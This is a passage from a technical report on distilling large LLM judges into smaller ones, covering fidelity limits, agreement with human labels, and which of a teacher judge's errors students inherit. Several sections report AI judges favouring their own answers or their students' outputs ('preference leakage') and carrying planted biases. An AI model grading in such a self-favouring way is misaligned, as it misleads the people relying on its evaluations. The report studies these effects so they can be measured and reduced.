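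Two judges can also rank models similarly but disagree on how good they are. In *CONTEXTADAPT*, the judges decided whether each answer was justified by the right professional rules. The share that passed was 28.9% with Command A as the judge and 50.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The judges' rankings of the models still had Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.98. A team could use either judge to choose a model, but the measured share of well-justified answers would depend on the judge.

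Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also found a possible case of favoritism. Command A scored its own recommended actions 4.7 points higher than expected from how its scores usually compare with the other two judges' scores. The 12 models' overall scores ranged only from 90.8% to 97.9%, so an advantage of that size could lift a model past several others. The researchers don't conclude that Command A recognized its own answers. In *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5.4 showed no sign of favoring OpenAI's models. Developers can look for favoritism by calculating the mean offset separately for each model, since an average over all models can hide it.

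A high rank correlation is easiest to get when the models differ widely, and it is little evidence that the judges agree on how to rank close competitors. The top two models in *AgentAbstain* were statistically tied, and they swapped places when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran its judge ten times on the same items and found that the noise in average scores was about as large as the typical gap between neighboring models. It recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

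### Judges of different sizes

The difference in size between two judges can also affect how often they agree. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges, ranging from an open 20-billion-parameter model to frontier models. The judges graded an AI agent's plans for calling a series of software tools, sometimes with the correct plan in the prompt and sometimes without.

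When the judges did not have the correct plan, kappa fell as the difference in their sizes grew (Spearman correlation −0.825). When they had it, the correlation was −0.171, which is too weak to show a trend among 15 pairs of judges. A likely explanation is that a judge with the correct plan mostly has to compare two plans, which a small model can do, while a judge without it has to work out the correct plan itself.

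Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, found something similar for factual questions whose answers are lists. Each judge compares the items on a model's list with a reference answer. Judges of 4 to 120 billion parameters rescored 9,045 answers, and the scores from every pair of judges had a Spearman correlation above 0.96. All the answers came from one model, so this shows that the judges ranked answers alike, but not that they would rank different models alike.

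The evidence on size is limited because each judge in *AgentJudgeBench* appears in five of the 15 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and because companies rarely publish the size of their closed models. None of the judges was trained on another's verdicts, so the result suggests how much a large and a small judge may disagree before distillation, which is meant to reduce that disagreement.

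Verma and colleagues also found that the judges agreed more when they weren't given the correct plan. Average agreement was 92.6% without it (kappa 0.559) and 79.1% with it (kappa 0.419). They attribute this to the prompt, which made full marks the default when the correct plan was missing. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from each judge's overall mix of scores, but not for agreement that comes from both judges following the same default on the same items.

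### The large judge's agreement with itself

A distilled judge can't predict how the large judge's verdicts will vary between runs, so this variation limits how high the distilled judge's measured fidelity can be.

Suppose the large judge passes an answer in 80% of runs. A distilled judge that always passes it will match a randomly chosen run 80% of the time, and no other strategy does better. The highest possible fidelity is therefore the share of runs in which the large judge gives its most common verdict, averaged over all answers.

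That limit is higher than the large judge's agreement with itself, so a distilled judge can match the large judge more often than a second run of the large judge would. Two runs of the large judge match when both pass the answer or both fail it, which happens 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time.

In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model's agreement with itself as a benchmark for its student. The teacher was a language-model agent that traded in a simulated market, but the method would also work for a judge. They ran the teacher 20 times on each of 1,998 decisions. Its agreement with its recorded decisions was 0.937 when it reused its original written analysis and 0.786 when it wrote a new analysis each time. A judge that writes out its reasons before each verdict could lose consistency in the same way.

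The student scored 0.910 with the teacher's analysis and 0.725 with its own, which is 97.1% and 92.3% of the teacher's level. These ratios overstate the student's performance, because a model that always made the same decision would reach 53.4% and 63.6%.

Some current judges are very consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 grade 774 agent runs eight times each. All eight verdicts matched on 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. A judge distilled from Opus 4.8 could reach about 97.7% fidelity on that task. If its fidelity were only 90%, randomness in the large judge would account for less than a quarter of the disagreements.

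Other judges vary more, especially when they have to choose between two good answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of strong answers 50 times and found that 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. On items like these, even a distilled judge that always gave the majority verdict would match a single run only about 86% of the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons from MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers.

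Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero doesn't remove all the variation in its verdicts. *TenetBench* (2026) explains that online services process requests in batches, and a different batch can slightly change the arithmetic, which can change the verdict. It cites work by Weng, Feng and Xie in which 0.7% to 6.8% of verdict pairs differed across three identical runs of one judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 16 judges at temperature zero and found that their average agreement with themselves was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, which is harder and has objectively correct answers.

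Comparing the distilled judge with the majority verdict from several runs of the large judge raises the limit on fidelity but takes more compute. In Yagubyan's experiment, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Dropping the items on which the large judge changes its verdict, as Chang and colleagues did with their training data, takes less compute. Doing this to a test set, however, inflates fidelity, because the distilled judge will still have to grade such items in use.

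Randomness in the large judge doesn't explain all disagreement between the two judges. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a study of distillation in general, found that students never fully reproduced their teachers' choices, even when both had the same design.

A very consistent large judge makes high fidelity possible, but its verdicts may still be poor. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a self-agreement score of 0.992, among the highest in their study. But it also picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would have been close to 50%. A distilled judge could copy those verdicts, including the bias, almost perfectly.

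## Does agreement with the large judge show that the distilled judge is right?

Fidelity measures how closely the distilled judge's verdicts match the large judge's, not whether those verdicts are right. A distilled judge with 100% fidelity has exactly the large judge's accuracy, which could be 95% or 55%. With lower fidelity, it can be more or less accurate than the large judge. Fidelity is therefore evidence of accuracy only if developers also know how accurate the large judge is on the same kind of item, and they need a human reference to measure that.

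### From fidelity to accuracy

When the only verdicts are pass and fail, two judges that agree on an item are both right or both wrong. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. A disagreement is a loss if the large judge was right and a repair if the distilled judge was. This gives:

accuracy of distilled judge = accuracy of large judge − losses + repairs

Losses and repairs, each measured as a share of all items, add up to *d*, the share of items on which the judges disagree. The two judges' accuracies can therefore differ by at most *d*. The distilled judge's accuracy is *d* lower than the large judge's if every disagreement is a loss, and *d* higher if every disagreement is a repair.

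Suppose fidelity is 95%, so *d* is 5%. The distilled judge is then right on 85% to 95% of items if the large judge is right on 90%, but on only 55% to 65% if the large judge is right on 60%.

Both figures have to come from the same data. The limit doesn't hold if a team measures fidelity on this month's traffic but takes the large judge's accuracy from an older, easier test set, because the large judge may be less accurate on the new traffic.

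On a scale with more than two grades, the judges can disagree and both be wrong. Their accuracies still can't differ by more than *d*, but losses and repairs may add up to less than *d*, so developers have to count them item by item. The limit applies to shares of items, not to kappa.

### How2Judge's errors

Chang and colleagues published all three agreement rates for the same 200 how-to instructions, so we can calculate the losses and repairs. How2Judge matched GPT-5 on 181 items (90.5%). GPT-5 matched the majority of the three annotators on 166 (83.0%), and How2Judge matched the majority on 161 (80.5%).

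The judges disagreed on 19 items, and How2Judge was right on five fewer than GPT-5. There must have been 12 losses and 7 repairs:

| | Of 200 items | Per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges right | 154 | 770 |
| Only GPT-5 right (losses) | 12 | 60 |
| Only How2Judge right (repairs) | 7 | 35 |
| Both judges wrong | 27 | 135 |

GPT-5 makes 170 errors per 1,000 items. How2Judge repeats 135 of them, judges the other 35 items correctly, and makes 60 new errors, for a total of 195. About 69% of its errors are therefore repeats of GPT-5's.

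Both judges made all of these errors, but the distilled judge did not necessarily inherit them from GPT-5. Some instructions are hard to grade, and an 8-billion-parameter model might have misjudged them whatever labels it had trained on. To find out how many errors came from GPT-5, the researchers would have to train the same model on different labels and see which errors disappeared.

How2Judge was more accurate than its agreement with GPT-5 alone would suggest. If it had disagreed with GPT-5 at random on 9.5% of items, it would have corrected about 3 of GPT-5's errors and gotten wrong about 16 items that GPT-5 had judged correctly, for an accuracy of 77%. Instead, it disagreed on 21% of the items GPT-5 got wrong and only 7% of those GPT-5 got right.

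How2Judge's errors nearly cancel out in the overall pass rate. The published accuracy for each verdict implies that the annotators marked 98 of the 200 items as failing. How2Judge missed 20 of those and wrongly failed 19 good items, so it failed 97 in total. A team that needs only the overall pass rate would get almost the right figure, even though about one verdict in five is wrong.

These numbers are imprecise because the sample has only 200 items. The 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points for How2Judge's accuracy and slightly less for GPT-5's. The interval for the gap between them runs from How2Judge being 1.8 points more accurate to GPT-5 being 6.8 points more accurate. Even if the two judges were equally accurate, 19 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 7 about 36% of the time. The share of How2Judge's errors that are repeats could be from about 54% to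 81%.

The test therefore doesn't establish that distillation made the judge less accurate. It does show that GPT-5 shares most of How2Judge's errors, so comparing the two judges would not reveal those errors.

### Is the large judge's accuracy an upper limit?

Le and colleagues call o3's agreement with LinkedIn's product experts the "effective upper bound" for the distilled judge. In people search, weighted kappa with the experts is 0.73 for the distilled judge and 0.77 for o3. In job search, it is 0.72 for the distilled judge and 0.76 for o3, compared with 0.78 among the experts themselves.

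The upper bound fits both LinkedIn products and How2Judge as a rule of thumb, but a distilled judge that corrects more errors than it adds will be more accurate than the judge it learned from. How2Judge corrected seven of GPT-5's errors, so it would have been more accurate than GPT-5 if it had added six or fewer of its own.

LinkedIn's own figures leave room for this too. Kappa has no simple limit like the one for accuracy, but correlations give a rough idea. If one judge has a correlation of *a* with the experts and *b* with a second judge, the second judge's correlation with the experts must lie between:

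*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With *a* = 0.77 and *b* = 0.81 (the kappa between o3 and the distilled judge for people search), the range runs from 0.25 to almost 1. The distilled judge could therefore agree with the experts very well or very poorly, so LinkedIn had to measure that agreement directly.

Some distilled judges match or exceed their large judges. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model trained on a 675-billion-parameter model's ratings of how sensitive a text is. The small model's average agreement with individual people (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.514, compared with 0.502 for the large model. Agreement varied widely around both averages (±0.26), so the result is better read as a tie. Zhang and colleagues' distilled judge for search agents outperformed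 its large judge, helped by filtered training data.

The upper-limit rule is still useful for planning. If the large judge agrees poorly with people, improving its rubric is safer than relying on distillation to correct its errors. But a team shouldn't use the rule to estimate a distilled judge's accuracy without testing that judge.

Agreement among experts, which is 0.83 for people search, isn't a strict limit either, though Le and colleagues also describe it as a practical ceiling for any judge. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the experts can agree with them more than they agree with one another. Suppose each annotator is right on 90% of pass-or-fail items and their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree 82% of the time, but a judge that is always right agrees with each of them 90% of the time.

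Distilling a second time makes accuracy harder to infer. LinkedIn's smallest model learned from the distilled judge, and Le and colleagues found a kappa of 0.767 between the two. Taking the distilled judge's grades as correct, they also scored the small model's ranking of the top five results at 0.968 out of 1. Both figures measure how closely the small model matches a judge whose own kappa with the experts is 0.73, so they don't show how often the small model is right.

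### What a human reference needs

The human reference determines what counts as an error, so its flaws affect every accuracy figure. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed how 284 recent language-technology papers used people to evaluate long generated texts. Only about half of the papers gave the guidelines their annotators followed. Very few reported statistical confidence or calculated in advance how many items they needed. The reviewers were lenient and gave credit for any information on a point, even if it was inadequate.

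If only one annotator labels each item, a disagreement with the judge could be either one's mistake. Using several annotators makes the labels more reliable. In the example above, where each annotator is right 90% of the time, the majority vote of three annotators is right 97% of the time. The gain is smaller if annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

Three annotators can still leave many labels in doubt. For How2Judge, alpha was 0.593 on a set split almost evenly between pass and fail, so any two annotators agreed on about 80% of items. (The 84.7% to 88.5% agreement that Chang and colleagues report comes from comparing each annotator with the other two together.) All three therefore agreed on roughly 140 of the 200 items, and a single vote decided the other 60. The gap between GPT-5 and How2Judge is only five items, so a different third annotator could have reversed it.

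The reference set for a judge meant to catch failures must contain many of them. To measure recall on failures to within ten percentage points, when true recall is about 80%, developers need about 60 failed answers. If 7% of answers fail, a random sample would need nearly 900 answers to include that many. Developers can instead add likely failures to the set, but they have to find them by some means other than the distilled judge's verdicts. Otherwise, the set will leave out the failures that the distilled judge misses.

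Test items should play no role in training or selecting the judge. Chang and colleagues kept their 200 test items out of the training data but used them to choose GPT-5 from the candidate judges. The best of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high, so GPT-5 might score slightly below 83.0% on new items. A team that also uses the reference to revise its rubric, as LinkedIn's did, needs a second set of labeled items that it doesn't use until the final test.

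**Separate results for split items.** *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators usually collect several human ratings for an item and reduce them to one "gold" label, even when the criteria allow several valid readings. A judge that gives a different but reasonable verdict then counts as wrong.

Le and colleagues give the example of a search for "entry level data analyst" that returns a job where experience is "preferred" but strong beginners are welcome. Product owners may reasonably disagree about how well the job fits the search. LinkedIn discusses such cases and writes the decision into its grading policy, which makes one verdict correct from then on. That works for a company that can decide what its own product should do. People who run a public benchmark have less authority to settle the question,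 so they can report accuracy separately for items on which people agreed and those on which they split. Wang and Deng did this for their dashboard judge, which was far less accurate on the split pairs.

### The alternative annotator test

Even with a good reference, it is hard to tell whether 80.5% accuracy is good enough. Individual people also disagree with the majority, so it is fairer to check whether the judge disagrees more often than a person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this. The test needs at least three annotators, who usually have to label only 50 to 100 items.

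The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person and the judge with the remaining annotators. Suppose three people label an answer pass, pass and fail, and the judge passes it. When the test leaves out the person who chose fail, the judge matches both of the others and that person matches neither, so the judge wins the item. When it leaves out one of the people who chose pass, the judge and that person each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

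For each annotator, the researchers calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half the annotators after a correction for multiple tests.

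The allowance, ε, can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the judge wins 12, the annotator wins 15 and they tie on 73. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 85% and the annotator's is 88%. With ε at 0.2, the judge beats the annotator (p ≈ 0.001 before the correction). With ε at 0.1, it doesn't (p ≈ 0.09). A pass therefore means that any shortfall is probably smaller than the researchers were willing to accept, not that the judge is as good as a person.

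In the original experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets, but the results depended heavily on the task. When grading images of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about color but did poorly on questions about shape.

The test can also give misleading results when most items have the same label. Experts rating the factual consistency of news summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. Most models gave the top score about 30% of the time and failed the test. Mistral 7B, the weakest model by the usual measure, passed because it also gave the top score to most summaries. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels, which would make it harder for a judge to pass this way.

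The original test requires the same annotators to label a common set of items, which is often impractical when hundreds of crowd workers each label a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If alpha is 0.60 among people, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha has to stay above 0.56 with the judge included.

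In simulations with 100 items, this version accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On a real image-labeling dataset with known correct answers, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Current models often fail. Omar and colleagues tested 18 of them on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets with at least one prompt. A large judge that passed on one task may therefore fail on another.

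Neither paper tests a judge trained on another judge's verdicts, but both methods need nothing from the judge except its labels, so they work just as well for a distilled judge. The distilled judge has to be tested separately, even if the large judge passed, because it can misjudge enough of the items the large judge got right to fail. Chang and colleagues have suitable data, with three annotators for each of 200 items, but they compared accuracies instead of running the test.

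A judge can pass the test by beating careless annotators, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed. Omar and colleagues advise against using their version of the test when alpha among the human annotators is below 0.2, because even a judge that answers at random can pass when alpha falls below 0.1.

A model can also pass against the whole group of annotators while agreeing poorly with some of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. When they tested each of 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed for every group. The other three failed for Latino annotators.

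### When the human labels are wrong

Both versions of the test reward agreement with people. Under the original version, the ideal judge for pass-or-fail items always gives the annotators' majority verdict, even when the majority is wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their version can't detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators.

Errors in human labels can make a judge look worse than it is, which is why o3's kappa rose when LinkedIn's team corrected its experts' labels. But an audit that checks only disagreements can make the judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge is right on 900 of 1,000 pass-or-fail items, the human labels are right on 940, and both are wrong on 20. Then only the label is wrong on 40 items, and only the judge is wrong on 80. The judge and the labels disagree on those 120 items, so the judge's measured accuracy is 88%, two points below its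 true accuracy of 90%. If reviewers recheck every disagreement and correct the 40 bad labels, measured accuracy rises to 92%, two points above the true figure, because the 20 shared mistakes are never checked and still count as correct.

The team could detect this by rechecking a random sample of the items on which the judge and the labels agree. The example has 880 such items, and a sample of 200 would contain four or five shared mistakes, enough to indicate that 92% is too high.

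The reviewers' independence matters too. When LinkedIn's team audited a disagreement, it read o3's reasoning. Reading the reasoning makes evidence easier to find, but a fluent explanation might persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong verdict. Reviewers who don't know which verdict came from the judge are a better check.

This kind of audit can inflate both judges' scores. Corrections prompted by the large judge can only move the human labels toward its verdicts, which the distilled judge has learned to reproduce. If reviewers wrongly accept one of the large judge's errors, the distilled judge is also marked correct when it repeats that error.

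For How2Judge, an audit would naturally start with the 27 items on which both judges disagreed with the majority of annotators. The annotators may be wrong on some of these, which would make both judges more accurate than their published figures suggest. But the annotators and judges all worked from the same reference instructions, which Chang and colleagues had extracted from web pages. They used GPT-4.1 to check whether each reference in the benchmark would achieve its goal, and 96.6% passed. A faulty reference could lead the annotators and both judges to the same wrong verdict, and that item would be among the 154 that appear to be correct.

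## Which of the large judge's errors does the distilled judge learn?

How2Judge repeated 27 of the 34 errors that GPT-5 made on the human-labeled how-to instructions. Whether a distilled judge repeats an error depends partly on the type of error. It tends to learn the large judge's systematic errors and lose its random ones. Systematic errors follow a pattern. For example, a model may score higher than people do or keep misclassifying certain topics (*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, 2026). Random errors vary unpredictably from item to item, such as when a text is ambiguous or the model's output changes between runs.

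### Why random errors fade and systematic ones don't

During training, the small model learns to predict the large judge's typical verdict for each kind of item. Suppose the large judge fails 90% of short wrong answers and passes the other 10% at random. Nothing in the text shows which answers it will wrongly pass, so the distilled judge's best prediction for each is a 90% chance of "fail". If the distilled judge returns its most likely verdict, it marks them all "fail" and does not reproduce the large judge's random errors.

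Now suppose the large judge passes 60% of wrong answers that are long and neatly formatted. The distilled judge learns that "pass" is the more likely verdict for such answers and passes all of them, so the error rate rises from 60% to 100%. Returning the most likely verdict removes errors that the large judge makes less than half the time on a kind of item, but makes errors more frequent if the large judge makes them more than half the time. If the distilled judge instead sampled its verdicts from its learned probabilities, it would reproduce both error rates.

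More training examples help the distilled judge estimate the large judge's typical verdict, but they don't make that verdict more correct. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove a version of this for a family of statistical models. If the teacher has a fixed bias, the error of a student that matches the teacher's predictions never falls below a certain level, however many examples the student gets.

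Language models' labeling errors are often systematic. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that these errors, unlike many artificially added ones, reflect how the categories are related. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a benchmark for finding names in text, in which real labeling errors were considerably harder to overcome in training than simulated ones. Experiments that add random errors to labels can therefore make distillation look safer than it is.

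Formatting is one source of systematic error. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed five large judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which is used to format headings, bold type and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A judge distilled from one of those four would probably learn this preference. Position bias was negligible in all five judges.

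### When the student does better than its teacher

If a distilled judge learns few of its large judge's random errors, it could agree with people more than the large judge does. The small privacy grader described earlier, which learned from Mistral Large 3's ratings of about 200,000 texts, may be an example. On 250 other texts, its agreement with the average human rating (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.737, compared with 0.716 for Mistral Large 3.

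*Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* suggests that training the small model smoothed out random variation in the large model's ratings. The paper does not test this hypothesis and warns against concluding that the small model is "more correct" than the large one. The small model's 0.021 lead in agreement with people, measured on 250 texts, could also be chance. Averaging several of the large model's ratings for each text would be one test of the hypothesis. If smoothing explains the gap, the averaged ratings should agree with people about as well as the small model does.

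*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) reports a much larger gain for a model that ranks texts. The researchers trained one ranking model on a judge's scores, then used that model to teach another. When a different judge evaluated both, the student scored 0.771 out of 1 and its teacher 0.577. The researchers hypothesize that the teacher had learned quirks of the first judge's scoring that the student didn't pick up.

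### Evidence that students copy errors

To separate copied errors from those caused by hard items, researchers need an identical model that learned without that teacher.

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, made this comparison in particle physics. A jet tagger predicts whether a top quark produced a jet, which is a spray of particles from a collider. They distilled six teachers into five small models and also trained each small model on the correct answers alone. In all 30 teacher-student pairings, the distilled model repeated more of its teacher's false positives than the same model trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a jet that hadn't come from a top quark, a student was more likely to get it wrong if its own teacher had.

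Even so, distillation removed many more errors than it added. This result is less reassuring for judges, because the jet taggers were trained on the correct answers as well as their teachers' predictions, while most distilled judges are trained only on the large judge's verdicts. The taggers also did worse where their teacher was weak. On the top-quark jets that were hardest for the teacher, which got about half of them wrong, models trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation shifted predictions toward the teacher's mistakes.

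Image classifiers show a smaller effect. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) altered images to fool a teacher. In one pairing, these images fooled an independently trained student 44% of the time and students distilled from that teacher 48% to 52% of the time. In a separate pairing, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally often, so distillation hadn't made the students easier to fool in general.

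Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, planted an error to see when it would spread. They trained teachers to leave the last item off a list of eight in about 20% of their outputs, which the students almost never did on their own. Whether the students learned to do it depended on the training method:

| Training method | Rise in the student's error rate |
|---|---|
| The student learns from text the teacher wrote | 19–23 percentage points |
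| The student writes, and training moves it toward the teacher's choice of each token (forward KL) | 13–23 points |
| The student writes, and the teacher scores the tokens the student chose (reverse KL) | Less than 0.05 points |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With reverse KL, the size of an update toward a choice depends on how likely the student already is to make it, so an error the student almost never makes is barely reinforced. If the teacher makes the error 20% of the time and the student 0.07%, the initial update toward the error is about 50 times smaller with reverse KL than with forward KL.

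Reverse KL may only delay when the student learns the error. When training ran five times as long, the student learned it in three of eight runs with Qwen3. Qwen3 students that already made the error in 0.11% of their outputs learned it within the normal training time.

Most distilled judges learn from text the teacher wrote, and this was the method that passed on the planted error. The students made the error at about the teacher's rate, even though it occurred at random. The error did not appear when the Qwen3 student always gave its most likely output, so developers who run a judge with some randomness should test it with the same randomness.

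A bias can also spread through labels that seem unrelated to it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained teacher models to favor the opinions of particular demographic groups and had them label data for ordinary tasks. Student models trained on those labels moved toward their teachers' preferences, even though the data contained no opinion questions.

### A direct test on judges

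The jet-tagging study and *ErrOPD* don't test judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states as a general rule that a judge distilled from a single teacher inherits the teacher's preferences for long answers, for answers in a particular position and for the teacher's own answers. There is direct evidence that distilled judges inherit the last of these preferences.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained copies of Mistral 7B, an open model, to compare answers. Each copy learned from the verdicts and explanations of a different large judge, or teacher. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs containing a deliberately flawed answer from GPT-4 and a better answer from another model. A judge that favors GPT-4's style will tend to choose the flawed answer.

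The copy of Mistral 7B trained by GPT-4 chose the better answer 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the copy trained by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 36.0% for the copy trained by Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral 7B scored 32.2% before this training. On ordinary comparisons, the copy trained by GPT-4 was usually more accurate than the one trained by GPT-3.5 Turbo, so being a worse judge in general doesn't explain its lower score here.

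The test doesn't isolate a preference for GPT-4. The flawed answers were designed to mislead, so a judge that favors any polished, detailed text would also do badly. But all the copies were tested on the same pairs, so the differences in their results must come from their training.

Some of the bias came from GPT-4's explanations. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had picked the same winner, the judge trained on GPT-4's output still did worse than the one trained on GPT-3.5's, at 18.0% against 23.0%. GPT-4's explanations often listed depth and extensive citations as strengths, and the judge trained on them gave weight to similar qualities while failing to notice when answers were off topic. A judge trained only on verdicts might inherit less of this bias.

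### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor models that learned from its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

For two large models *i* and *j*, the preference leakage score is:

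½ × [(WR(*i*,*i*) − AVG(*i*,*j*)) / AVG(*i*,*j*) + (WR(*j*,*j*) − AVG(*j*,*i*)) / AVG(*j*,*i*)]

WR(*i*,*j*) is the win rate that judge *j* gives to *i*'s student, and AVG(*i*,*j*) is the average of WR(*i*,*i*) and WR(*i*,*j*). The score is positive when judges rate their own students higher than the other judge does. Both judges see the same answers, so a real difference in quality between the students doesn't by itself raise the score.

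| Pair of large models | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two judges are equally biased and there are no ties, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins, while the other judge gives that student 38%. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that the two have similar preferences, so each would pick the other's student about as often as its own.

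The effect seems to come largely from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The large judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier was 82.4% accurate at identifying which student wrote an answer.

The effect is smaller when the judge is a different model from the same company as the model that wrote the training answers. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the two models were closely related, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares judges with human labels and with unrelated judges, shows that judges don't always favor models from their own family. GPT-5 favored GPT-4o mini's answers by 5.3 points, but GPT-4o mini marked down an older GPT-4 model by 7.0 points.

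No published study appears to have tested whether a distilled judge favors models trained on its large judge's answers. It is reasonable to infer that it does, since distilled judges can learn to prefer the large judge's own answers, and models trained on those answers pick up their style. Researchers could test this by distilling one judge from GPT-4o and another from Gemini, then calculating the leakage score with the distilled judges in place of the large ones. Until someone does, a team that trained its model on GPT-5's answers would be wise not to grade it only with a judge distilled from GPT-5.

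### Errors that models share without distillation

Capable models often make the same errors even when neither learned from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

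Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so 33% is too low a baseline. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used other models' answers to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. Among 18 models from six families, some pairs still failed together more often than those estimates predicted.

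In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose answers and errors resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. They also found that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable.

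A distilled judge can also inherit a bias from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models. It found that reward models trained on identical data had different value biases if they started from different base models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor their base model's answers, and that their training data adds a separate preference.

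For How2Judge, the right control would be the same base model trained on the same items with human labels. If this control also made 22 of the 27 shared errors, GPT-5's labels would explain at most the other five.

*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) ran this kind of control on small text classifiers. On a product-sorting task, a classifier trained on a 3-billion-parameter model's labels was right 66% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the reference labels. On two other datasets, the model that wrote the labels and the classifier trained on them both did poorly on rare categories. A frontier model would probably write better labels than a 3-billion-parameter one, so the gap for a distilled judge could be much smaller.

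Labeling all 73,000 training items by hand as a control would cost about $1.3 million, at the $18 an item that Chang and colleagues paid for their test set. Labels from a different large judge could cost a few hundred dollars, but that judge may share some of GPT-5's errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at items where the two large judges disagree, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their jet taggers. If each student tends to repeat its own teacher's errors on those items, that teacher's labels are the likely cause.

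### Reducing inherited errors

Running the large judge several times doesn't remove its systematic errors, and checking its verdicts against another model's may not either. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, keeping only the examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed barely changed the judge's score on the flawed GPT-4 answers.

They also tried several ways of combining GPT-4 with a second model. The table shows how often each resulting judge chose the better answer over the flawed one from GPT-4:

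| Training | With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the second model | With Qwen2.5 7B as the second model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels only | 18.2% | 18.2% |
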